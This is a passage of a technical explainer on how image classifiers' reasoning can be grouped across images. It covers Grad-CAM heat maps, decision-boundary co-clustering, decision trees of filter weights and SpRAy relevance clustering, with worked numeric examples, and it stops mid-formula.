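# Explaining groups of images by the reasoning an image classifier applies to them, and ranking images by shared reasoning

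## What it means for images to share a model's reasoning

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". It can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. Suppose it labels two photographs of horses "horse". In the first, the label depends on the animal. In the second, it depends on a photographer's watermark in the corner, because many horse pictures in the training data carried that watermark. Erasing the watermark would change the second photograph's label, but erasing a corner of the first would not change its label. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real classifier, of an older type than a neural network, that relied on such a mark. A shortcut is a feature like this watermark, which predicts the label in the data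 but is not part of the task.

Accuracy figures cannot distinguish the two photographs, since both answers are right. Explaining individual predictions can distinguish them, but each explanation covers only one image. Some methods therefore search a large collection of unlabeled images, called the reference images, for those that share a network's decision logic. Decision logic means whatever in the network determines its prediction on an image. These methods have three kinds of output: a group of images that the network classifies for the same reason, a summary of that reason, and a ranking of other images by how similarly the network treats them.

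### From pixels to class scores

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, which process an image in two stages. First, convolutional layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly one pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier layers, so the patterns progress from edges and patches of colour to parts of objects, such as a muzzle or a wheel. The output of the last convolutional layer is called the feature map. In VGG-16, a network used often in this literature, each channel of the feature map is a 14 by 14 grid, and each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the image.

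The fully connected layers then combine all the numbers in the feature map into one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, write $\psi(x)$ for the feature map of an image $x$ and $G$ for the fully connected layers, so that the scores for $C$ classes are

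$$F(x) = G(\psi(x)) = [F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)].$$

Several methods study only $G$, which keeps the problem manageable. However, they cannot distinguish two images with the same feature map, even if the convolutional layers computed that map differently for each image.

### Computing a heat map

A heat map is a picture showing how much each region of an image counted towards the prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a way of computing one that many later methods borrow. It starts from gradients. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ (before the softmax), the gradient at one cell of channel $A^k$ is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the channel gives the channel's weight:

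$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels, with every negative value set to zero (an operation with the name ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose the feature map of the paddock photograph has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. Channel 1 has high values at a horse's outline, and channel 2 has high values at thin dark strokes, which in this photograph are the twigs of a hedge.

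| Cell | Channel 1 | Its gradient | Channel 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average 2 and those of channel 2 average −1, so the top-left cell gets 2 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 8. The heat falls on the left half of the picture, where the horse is. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they want only regions that raise the chosen class's score. Regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the maps look blurred.

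### From one image to many

The weights 2 and −1 were computed for the paddock photograph. In real networks the layers after the feature map are nonlinear, so the gradients, and therefore the weights, change from image to image. If those layers were linear, every image would have the same gradients and weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a deep network that recognises ships, relying most on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others.

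Suppose that in the watermarked photograph channel 1 has a 1 at the bottom left, from a faint trace of the horse, and channel 2 has a 4 at the bottom right, where the thin strokes are now the watermark's lettering. All other cells are zero. If the weights for this image are 0 and 1.5, its heat map is 6 at the bottom right and zero everywhere else. With the weights borrowed from the paddock photograph, the bottom-left cell gets 2 and the bottom-right cell gets −4, which is set to zero. The borrowed explanation therefore marks the horse and hides the watermark that produced the label. Lam and colleagues also note that an explanation fitted to one image is highly sensitive to the noise in that image.

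A group explanation is one explanation meant to hold for every image in a group. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows what it can add. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% on a separate test. Heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class unchanged, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. A single heat map centred on a face would not have been enough to reveal the shortcut, which became clear only from a pattern across many pictures. Those pictures presumably included male doctors the network labelled correctly as well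 as male nurses it labelled wrongly. People found the pattern by eye, which is slow and does not scale to large collections.

There is also a formal way to state what a joint explanation contributes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, writing about research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, define the "co-explanation" of an explanation $E$ for observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

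$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together, given the explanation, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Suppose two photographs each have a probability of one half of getting the label "horse". If the explanation traces both labels to the same watermark, so that either both photographs get the label or neither does, the probability that both are "horse" is one half instead of one quarter, and the co-explanation is log 2. If the photographs have two unrelated explanations, one for each, the co-explanation is zero.

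### Three kinds of likeness

To search for images that share a model's reasoning, we need to define similarity. Two images can be similar in their pixels, in the content a person sees, or in how the network processes them, and these three kinds of similarity are easy to confuse.

Pixel similarity compares two images pixel by pixel. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* that a shift or rotation a person would barely notice can change it a great deal. Zhang and Isola (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected human judgements of similarity and found that the internal activations of neural networks matched them far better than standard pixel-based measures did. Pixel similarity is also a poor guide to how a network treats images. Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible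 change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, and VGG-16 then assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999.

A network may not treat two images alike just because people see similar content in them, even though network activations agree with people better than pixels do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave people and VGG-16 the same task of picking the odd one out of three object pictures. People chose mostly by what the objects mean, such as whether they are food, while the network's choices depended much more on visual properties such as roundness or colour. In a related study of other networks, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found a network that placed lizards close to certain plants and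 fruits because of similar texture, colour or background.

The gap is widest for pictures that Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen layer of a network. From that layer on, the network processes both pictures in almost the same way and gives them the same label. When the researchers matched late layers, people choosing among 16 categories recognised the resulting pictures at close to chance level. This was true for all ten standard vision networks they tested. A method that grouped such a picture with its photograph would be right about the network, although the group would look absurd to a person.

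Producing the same output, by contrast, is too weak a test of shared reasoning. Charpiat and colleagues write that "a same output might be obtained for different reasons", as with the two horse photographs.

### Four stand-ins for reasoning

Likeness of treatment therefore has to refer to something inside the network, and researchers have used four measurable stand-ins for the decision logic.

- Decision boundaries: Lam and colleagues use flat surfaces that separate the predicted classes in the space of feature maps, and count images as sharing a logic when the same set of surfaces encloses them.
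- Heat maps: Lapuschkin and colleagues compute a heat map for every image and look for clusters of similar maps.
- Concepts: other methods look in the network's internal activations for directions or clusters that correspond to a recognisable visual property, such as stripes, and ask which of these contributed to each prediction.
- Gradients: Charpiat and colleagues take gradients with respect to the network's own adjustable parameters (Grad-CAM takes them with respect to the feature map) and call two images similar when a parameter change that moves the output for one also moves the output for the other.

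Each of these leaves something out. A heat map, for instance, shows where the evidence was but not what it was, so a watermark and a horse's hoof in the same corner can produce similar maps.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A stand-in can miss part of the network's decision logic, so an explanation built on it may look right but be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. In one example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation of the model's reasons than with a convincing but false one.

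The two qualities diverge because people judge an explanation by what they would have looked at themselves. A heat map centred on the horse satisfies a viewer whether or not the network used the horse. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

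A Grad-CAM map can look reasonable and still be false. If the fully connected layers in the example above ignored the bottom row of the grid, the gradients there would be zero, and the channel weights would halve from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5. The bottom-left cell would still score 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, despite having no influence on the prediction, because Grad-CAM applies one weight to a whole channel. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports the same problem in a trained network that could not use the lower part of its images. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family still assigned positive scores there.

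Selvaraju and colleagues measured both qualities for their own method. To test plausibility, they showed crowd workers heat maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, against 44% with an older gradient-based method. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time and compared the changes in the network's score with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for the other methods, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM was therefore more faithful than the other methods by this measure, but the agreement was still weak.

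Covering patches is only one possible measure. Researchers rely on such proxies because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every proxy carries assumptions, and one of those that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature matters for groups of images. It holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with the same output would then count as unfaithful. Yet the two horse photographs look alike to a person and have the same label, and a faithful method must explain them differently. The assumption is safe only if "similar" means that the network treats the inputs similarly, which is what group methods are meant to determine.

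Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will therefore fail on some input. They propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular inputs and for neighbourhoods of similar inputs. A group explanation covers such a neighbourhood, and it can hold for most images in the group while failing for a few.

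## Finding images enclosed by the same decision boundaries

The method of Lam and colleagues uses decision boundaries as a stand-in for the network's reasoning. Starting from one input image, it looks for a set of flat surfaces in the space of feature maps that encloses the input and as many reference images as possible, while excluding images the network labels differently. The enclosed images form the group, and the surfaces are its explanation, which Lam and colleagues call a representative interpretation. The method needs no human labels because it uses only the network's predicted labels.

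### How ReLU layers divide the space

The method relies on the network having ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the layers together compute one linear function.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built an explanation method called OpenBox on this fact. They call the list of all neuron states the network's configuration for an input. They proved that the inputs with a given configuration fill a convex polytope, which is a region with flat sides where the straight line between any two points stays inside. Within one polytope the class scores before the softmax are

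$$\hat{W}x + \hat{b},$$

with the same $\hat{W}$ and $\hat{b}$ for every input $x$. Two images in the same polytope therefore have the same explanation, because the network applies the same weights to both.

A network with $N$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^N$ configurations, but far fewer occur in practice. Chu and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of clothing. The 8,000 training images produced 78 of the 1,024 possible configurations for boots and bags, and 23 for coats and pullovers. For about half of the sampled test images, the explanation was identical to that of the image's nearest neighbour.

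Networks for photographs are much larger. Lam and colleagues used VGG-19, whose standard version has 8,192 ReLU neurons in its fully connected layers, so two photographs are unlikely to share a configuration. OpenBox groups would be exact but would often contain only one image. Lam and colleagues therefore object that OpenBox's explanations hold only in a very small neighbourhood.

The solution is to ignore most of the surfaces. When a neuron switches on or off, the network's weights change but the predicted label may not. The label can change only where the two highest class scores are equal. In a ReLU network, these ties lie on pieces of hyperplanes called linear boundaries, which are flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them. Extending them all across the whole space of feature maps divides it into convex cells. Each cell contains only one label, because the label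 can't change without crossing a linear boundary.

A single convex region usually cannot hold a whole class. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that in a ReLU network, the feature maps with one label form a union of polyhedra. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) notes that in deep networks this union can be non-convex or even disconnected. Dog images may therefore occupy several separate pieces of the space, each with its own boundaries, which lets the method find different groups within a class. These pieces are not guaranteed to mean anything to a person. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes polytopes, rather than neurons or directions, as the basic units of a network, and treats it as a prediction to be tested that polytope boundaries follow semantic boundaries.

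### Choosing which boundaries to use

Let $R$ be the set of reference images and $D(x)$ the reference images to which the network gives a different label from the input $x$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all linear boundaries and $P(x)$ the boundaries chosen for $x$. The decision region consists of every feature map on the same side as $\psi(x)$ of every chosen boundary. Writing $P(x)$ for this region too, Lam and colleagues state the task as

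$$\max_{P(x)\subseteq\mathcal{P}} |P(x)\cap R| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |P(x)\cap D(x)| = 0.$$

The goal is to maximise representativeness, the number of reference images inside the region. Adding a boundary can only shrink the region, so a boundary is worth adding only if it excludes images with other labels. Lam and colleagues call this co-clustering because the solution selects images and boundaries at the same time.

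Nobody can list all the boundaries of a large network, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The method therefore works with a sample $\mathcal{Q}$. It picks reference images at random and computes one boundary from each. Let $\Delta G(t)$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores for a feature map $t$. The boundary computed from an image $x'$ is the hyperplane $\langle W,t\rangle + b = 0$, where

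$$W = \frac{\partial \Delta G(t)}{\partial t}\Big|_{t=\psi(x')}, \qquad b = \Delta G(\psi(x')) - \langle W,\psi(x')\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle W,t\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $W$ and $t$. The gradient $W$ gives how much the gap changes with each number in the feature map, and $b$ is set so that the linear function equals the actual gap at the image. The hyperplane is where the linear function is zero, so it marks where the top two classes would tie if the network stayed linear from the image to the hyperplane.

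Lam and colleagues sampled 50 boundaries in all their main experiments. In tests with 1 to 70 boundaries, the regions reproduced the network's labels poorly when there were very few boundaries. Agreement rose with more boundaries and then levelled off, so they chose 50. Their reference images were 2,500 training images per class for three datasets and all 3,000 training images for the fourth.

If the sampled boundaries don't include one that separates the input from some cat, no selection of them can exclude that cat, and the requirement of zero images with other labels cannot be met. Lam and colleagues therefore allow up to $\delta$ such images. They set $\delta$ to $\tau(x)$, the number of images in $D(x)$ that lie on the input's side of every sampled boundary, which is the smallest value for which a solution exists. This choice also gives purity priority over size, since the method will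 exclude any number of dogs to exclude one more cat that some sampled boundary can remove.

### The greedy rule at work

Fifty boundaries have about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to try one by one. Lam and colleagues show that the problem is an instance of submodular cost submodular cover. A function of a set is submodular if adding an item to a larger set increases the function by no more than adding the same item to a smaller set inside it. The problem can be restated as minimizing the number of excluded reference images, $|R|-|P(x)\cap R|$, while excluding at least $|D(x)|-\delta$ images with other labels. Both counts of excluded images are submodular because a region with more boundaries contains fewer images, leaving fewer for a new boundary to exclude. Problems of this kind are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

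The method uses a greedy rule instead. It starts with no boundaries and repeatedly adds the boundary $\mathbf{h}$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{reference images that } \mathbf{h} \text{ removes}}{\text{reference images with other labels that } \mathbf{h} \text{ removes}}.$$

It stops when at most $\delta$ images with other labels remain.

Suppose the reference images are six dogs (d1 to d6) and four cats (c1 to c4), the network labels them all correctly, and the input is d1. The sample contains three boundaries.

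| Boundary | Images on the far side from d1 | Ratio at step 1 | Ratio at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | c2, c3, c4, d6 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| h2 | c1, c2 | 2/2 = 1 | already chosen |
| h3 | c1, c3, d4, d5 | 4/2 = 2 | 3/1 = 3 |

Each cat lies beyond at least one boundary, so $\tau$(d1) is 0 and the algorithm must remove every cat. It first chooses h2, which removes two cats and no dogs. At the second step, h1 would remove c3, c4 and d6, a ratio of 3/2, while h3 would remove c3, d4 and d5, a ratio of 3. The algorithm chooses h1 and stops, with d1 to d5 in the group and no cats. The table shows submodularity, because h1 removes three cats if chosen first but only two after h2. If $\delta$ were 2, the algorithm would stop after h2 with all six dogs and two cats.

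This is the best possible result, since the only other pair of boundaries that removes every cat, h1 and h3, keeps just three dogs. The greedy rule does not always find the best result. Suppose one boundary removes all four cats and d5 and d6, a ratio of 6/4, and another removes c1, c2, c3 and d4, a ratio of 4/3. The rule selects the second boundary because its ratio is lower, but must then add the first to remove c4. This leaves three dogs, while the first boundary alone would have left four.

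The published rule for breaking ties also contains a mistake. Lam and colleagues write that when several boundaries make the numerator zero, the algorithm takes the one with the largest denominator. But the cats are reference images too, so any boundary that removes a cat has a numerator of at least 1, and the numerator can be zero only if the denominator is also zero. They presumably meant the numerator to count only images with the input's label. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) define it that way in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, which presents a later version of the method by largely the same team. They also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the numerator, so that among boundaries that remove no images with the input's label, the algorithm first picks the one that removes the most images with other labels.

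The mistake affects only ties. If a boundary removes $s$ images with the input's label and $o$ images with other labels, the printed ratio is $(s+o)/o = 1 + s/o$, which puts boundaries in the same order as $s/o$. Suppose that another boundary, h4, removes c1, c2 and c3 but no dogs. Under the corrected rule, the algorithm takes h4 and then h1. Under the printed rule, h2 and h4 tie at 1, so the algorithm may take h2, then h4, then h1. The same five dogs remain either way, but the printed rule can give an explanation with three boundaries instead of two, which changes the heat map.

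### One set of weights for the whole group

A set of hyperplanes in a space with about 100,000 dimensions is not something a person can inspect, so Lam and colleagues turn it into heat maps. The coefficients $W$ of a boundary have the same shape as a feature map, with one number for every cell of every channel. If the input lies on the negative side of the boundary, the method first reverses the signs of $W$ and $b$. It then averages $W$ over the $Z$ cells of each channel to get that channel's weight:

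$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j W^k_{ij}.$$

It then applies these weights to the image's feature map and normalises the result, as in Grad-CAM. This gives one heat map per boundary, and the final map is their average.

The weights come from the boundaries, so they are the same for every image in the group. The maps still differ because each image has its own feature map. In a simplified example with two of the enclosed dogs, each feature map has two cells and two channels. The channel weights are 1 and 0 for h1, and −1 and 2 for h2, and normalising a map means dividing it by its largest value.

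| Image and cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map from h1 | Map from h2 | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, left | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d1, right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d2, left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d2, right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In d2, for instance, h2 gives the right cell −1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 1 and the left cell 2, which become 0.5 and 1 after normalising. If channel 1 recorded ears and channel 2 recorded snouts, h1 would mark the ears in both photographs, wherever they appeared.

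These maps use the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so they show what favoured "dog" over "cat" and omit features that raise both scores equally. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of only one class score, so its map shows what raised the score for "dog".

In one published example, the network classified a photograph as "non-food". The most similar images in its group all contained people, and the heat maps made with the shared weights highlighted human bodies in every image. Lam and colleagues compared this group with the input's nearest neighbours in feature-map space, which contained large areas of natural scenery. With the input's Grad-CAM weights, the heat maps highlighted a person in the input but scenery in these neighbours. They conclude that people are the common reason in the group their method found. The example shows that the group and its maps are consistent with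 each other, but it does not show that the network would have changed its answer without the people. It is also a single example that the researchers selected. They used masking to test the maps on larger sets of images and ran a small user study.

Averaging $W$ over the cells discards information about position. Which side of a boundary an image falls on depends on the sum of $W^k_{ij}\psi^k_{ij}(x)$ over all cells and channels, plus $b$. A map of these products, summed over channels, would explain why the image is in the group. The published map instead replaces each $W^k_{ij}$ with its channel's average and then drops the negative values, so it can highlight a cell that had no effect on which side the image fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same weakness in Grad-CAM.

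### When a sampled boundary is not a real one

Lam and colleagues state that the hyperplane computed from any image is exactly one of the network's linear boundaries. That is true only if the network stays linear between the image and the hyperplane, or happens to have the same tie surface elsewhere. Suppose that a feature map is a single number $t$ and the dog score minus the cat score is

$$t - 1 - 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2).$$

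The network predicts "dog" when $t$ is above 1 and "cat" when it is below. A dog at $t = 1.5$ has a gap of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, so $b = -1$ and the formula correctly puts the boundary at $t = 1$. A dog at $t = 4$ is beyond the bend at $t = 2$. Its gap is 1.5 and its gradient is 0.25, so $b = 0.5$ and the formula puts the boundary at $t = -2$. The scores aren't tied there, because the cat score is 3 higher. A cat at $t = 0$ would fall on the dog's side of this false boundary.

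Images that the network classifies with a wide margin are the most likely source of such boundaries. In an experiment on artificial points in a plane, Chu and colleagues found that polytopes away from the network's decision boundary contained points of only one class. For an image in such a polytope, the hyperplane from the formula lies outside the polytope, where the linear function no longer describes the network. Recomputing the gradient at a point where two of the network's scores are equal would avoid the problem, but the published method computes gradients only at the sampled images.

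The greedy rule chooses boundaries by the labels of the images on each side, so it tends to skip a false boundary that doesn't separate images with different labels. In the researchers' tests, the final regions also reproduced most of the network's labels. However, the rule can still choose a false boundary that happens to separate dogs from cats, and its coefficients then go into the heat map even though the network's label does not change at that boundary.

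A related problem affects datasets with more than two classes. Each sampled boundary separates the top two classes of the image it came from, which may not include the input's class. Lam and colleagues used retinal scans with four labels, one for healthy eyes and three for diseases. A boundary between two of the diseases could enter the explanation of a scan labelled "normal" if it excluded enough diseased scans. The heat map would then partly show how the network tells one disease from another. The other three datasets had only two classes, so this could not happen.

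Even if all the boundaries are real, sharing a decision region is weaker than sharing a polytope in the sense of Chu and colleagues. Two enclosed dogs can have different configurations, so the network may apply different weights to them, and Grad-CAM could give them quite different maps. Conversely, d6 in the example is outside the group although the network classifies it as a dog. It may be cut off by a stretch of h1 that extends past the place where the scores tie, and the network does not treat the two sides of that stretch differently. Being enclosed by the chosen boundaries means only that the images lie on the same side of each one. Lam and colleagues write that these images share the same decision logic, which is a stronger claim and depends on how little the network's weights vary inside the region.

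### Networks outside the method's reach

The method ignores the convolutional layers, and in many networks the layers it analyses are too simple for it. VGG-19 has several fully connected layers with ReLU neurons between them, but many later networks, including residual networks, average each channel and then apply a single linear layer. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) shows, in a proof about classifier boundaries, that a linear output layer has one hyperplane for each pair of classes and one convex cell for each class. With two classes, every reference image would yield the same hyperplane, and the method would put every image with the label "horse" into one group. That group would include both the photograph whose label came from the animal and the one whose label came from the watermark, with the same channel weights. Their different reasons would appear only in their feature maps,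 which the boundary does not separate.

Smooth activation functions break the assumption in another way. Most vision transformers use GELU, which resembles ReLU but bends gradually, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear either. The gradient formula still gives a hyperplane for each image, but it is only an approximation near that image, and there are no polytopes within which it would be exact. Analysing only the transformer's final linear layer would restore the exact geometry, but each class would again have just one cell.

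### An extension to graphs

Bajaj and colleagues adapted the method to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For each class, they look for the region that covers the most training graphs with that label, remove those graphs from the class's list, and search again among the rest until every graph belongs to a region. In the earlier example, the first region might cover d1 to d5 and the second d6. Lam and colleagues instead start from one image and find a single group around it.

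Bajaj and colleagues also explain predictions differently, by training a second neural network to pick out a small set of edges from each graph. The network is trained mainly to meet two conditions: the chosen edges alone should keep the graph on the same side of every boundary of its region, and removing them should push the graph across at least one boundary. The method uses the boundaries to help find a change that would alter the prediction, rather than averaging them into a picture.

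Bajaj and colleagues also trained the same explanation network without the boundaries, using only the classifier's confidence in the predicted class, a comparison that Lam and colleagues did not make. On two sets of real molecules and one artificial dataset, the version with boundaries chose edges whose removal reduced that confidence more. Its explanations also changed less when the researchers added noise to the graphs. This is direct evidence that sampled boundaries carry useful information about a network's decisions, although it comes from graphs and not photographs. The extension still applies only to piecewise linear networks, and Bajaj and colleagues leave other kinds to future work.

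*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) also uses regions, but to explain single predictions. Each explanation is a region of the input space around a sample. The paper illustrates this on a network with three inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons, which is small enough to draw the region. Regions of photographs have too many dimensions to draw, so Lam and colleagues need heat maps and example images.

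### Grouping images by the weights the network applies

An alternative is to compare the weights directly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, define the rationale of a prediction as the set of object parts, or the filters that detect them, that contribute to it. Their example is a network that may recognise a standing bird by its head and a flying bird by its wings. They use the same piecewise linear property as Lam and colleagues, and write the score $y$ of one class as

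$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}x^{(h,w,d)} + b, \qquad g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is now the feature map, $h$ and $w$ give the position of a cell and $d$ is the channel. The weights $g$ vary from image to image because different ReLU neurons are on. By combining the cells of each channel, the method reduces $g$ to a vector $\mathbf{g}$ with one entry per filter.

The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. Each image of the class starts as its own node, with its own $\mathbf{g}$, and the algorithm then merges two nodes at a time. A merged node gets the direction $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ that has the highest total cosine similarity to the vectors of its images, so images end up together when the network weights their filters in similar proportions. The node also keeps only a subset of the filters, to make the explanation short. The algorithm chooses pairs so that the tree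 still gives high scores to images of the class but has few nodes just below the root. It stops when merging no longer improves the balance between these two aims. To explain a new image, one starts at the root and moves at each step to the child node whose weights are most similar to the image's own.

The groups differ from those of Lam and colleagues in that two images far apart in feature-map space can share a node if the network applies similar weights to them, and two images inside one decision region can fall in different nodes. Similar weights can still produce different contributions, because a filter contributes only if it is active. For example, the network could give the watermark filter the same weight for a horse image without a watermark as for one with a watermark. If only a linear layer follows the feature map, $\mathbf{g}$ is the same for every image, so the tree cannot separate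 them.

For the nodes to make sense to people, each filter has to represent a recognisable part, but filters in ordinary networks often respond to a mixture of parts and textures. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a new convolutional layer and a training penalty, the filter loss, which pushes each filter to respond at one location in an image, or not at all if its part is absent. They then retrain the network to recognise a single category and assign a part name to each filter by hand or from existing annotations. The filter loss does not work with the skip connections of residual networks. A more serious problem is that the tree explains the modified network, and retraining could remove a shortcut that the original network used or introduce a new one. Lam and colleagues avoid this problem because they leave the network unchanged.

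Zhang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy an explanation loses when images share it. For each image, they computed the overlap between the filters' contributions according to the tree and their actual contributions, where 1 means a perfect match. The table gives their results for VGG-16 on 30 animal categories. Layer 2 of the tree lies just below the root, and the leaves are the individual images.

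| Layer of the tree | Average number of nodes | Overlap with actual contributions | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0 |
| 10 | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7 |
| 50 | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6 |
| 100 | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7 |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 87.8 |

With about five groups per category, the group explanation matches less than a quarter of the filters' actual contributions. Part of the loss is deliberate, because a node leaves out filters of minor importance. Other networks did better at the same layer, with overlaps of up to 0.47 for AlexNet, an older and smaller network. But explanations short enough to read were still far from accurate for any one image.

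The last column shows the opposite trend. The network itself was 96.7% accurate. The coarsest explanations came closest to that figure, and the leaves, which reproduce the contributions perfectly, were the least accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tree summarises only images of the category, so its finer nodes are no better at telling them from other images. An explanation can therefore agree closely with a network's labels while describing its reasons poorly, and this caution applies equally to decision regions.

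Later methods replace the network with a decision tree trained to copy it. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes several, including CNN2DT, which displays the tree for visual analysis. The paper also notes that the structure of learned trees can be unstable when the amount of training data changes. Such a tree needs no special filters, but its branches reflect the network's reasoning only to the extent that the tree copies the network faithfully.

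## Clustering images by their heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heat maps of one class at a time so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of separate explanations. SpRAy needs only a heat map for each image, whereas the methods that compare boundaries or weights need a piecewise linear network. It also works on classifiers that are not neural networks, if heat maps can be computed for them.

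### Passing the score back to the pixels

SpRAy gets its heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$, its relevance. The shares must add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

This conservation rule also holds at every step on the way. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to $z_{ij}$, the amount that neuron $i$ contributed to its activation. Neuron $i$ collects what it receives from all the neurons above it:

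$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and two neurons in the layer below contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. Relevance can be negative, which marks evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whereas LRP continues to the pixels and so gives finer maps. A plain gradient map shows how the score would change if a pixel changed, while LRP divides the network's actual score among the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP and gradient maps on a network that plays the video game Breakout. The LRP maps marked the ball, but the gradient maps marked the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's score most.

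Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. LRP has several rules for different kinds of layer, all designed around conservation, and they produce different maps. One of them, the flat rule, gives every input of a neuron an equal share regardless of what that input contributed. A map can therefore satisfy conservation without being faithful, and any error in the maps carries over to SpRAy's results.

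### Finding groups with a graph

Lapuschkin and colleagues next shrink the maps to a common size by adding up the relevance within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, which turns each map into a list of 400 numbers. This speeds up the clustering and makes it more robust. They got qualitatively similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

SpRAy then builds a graph in which each image is a node. It links two images if either map is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images. The matrix $W$ has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each image's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

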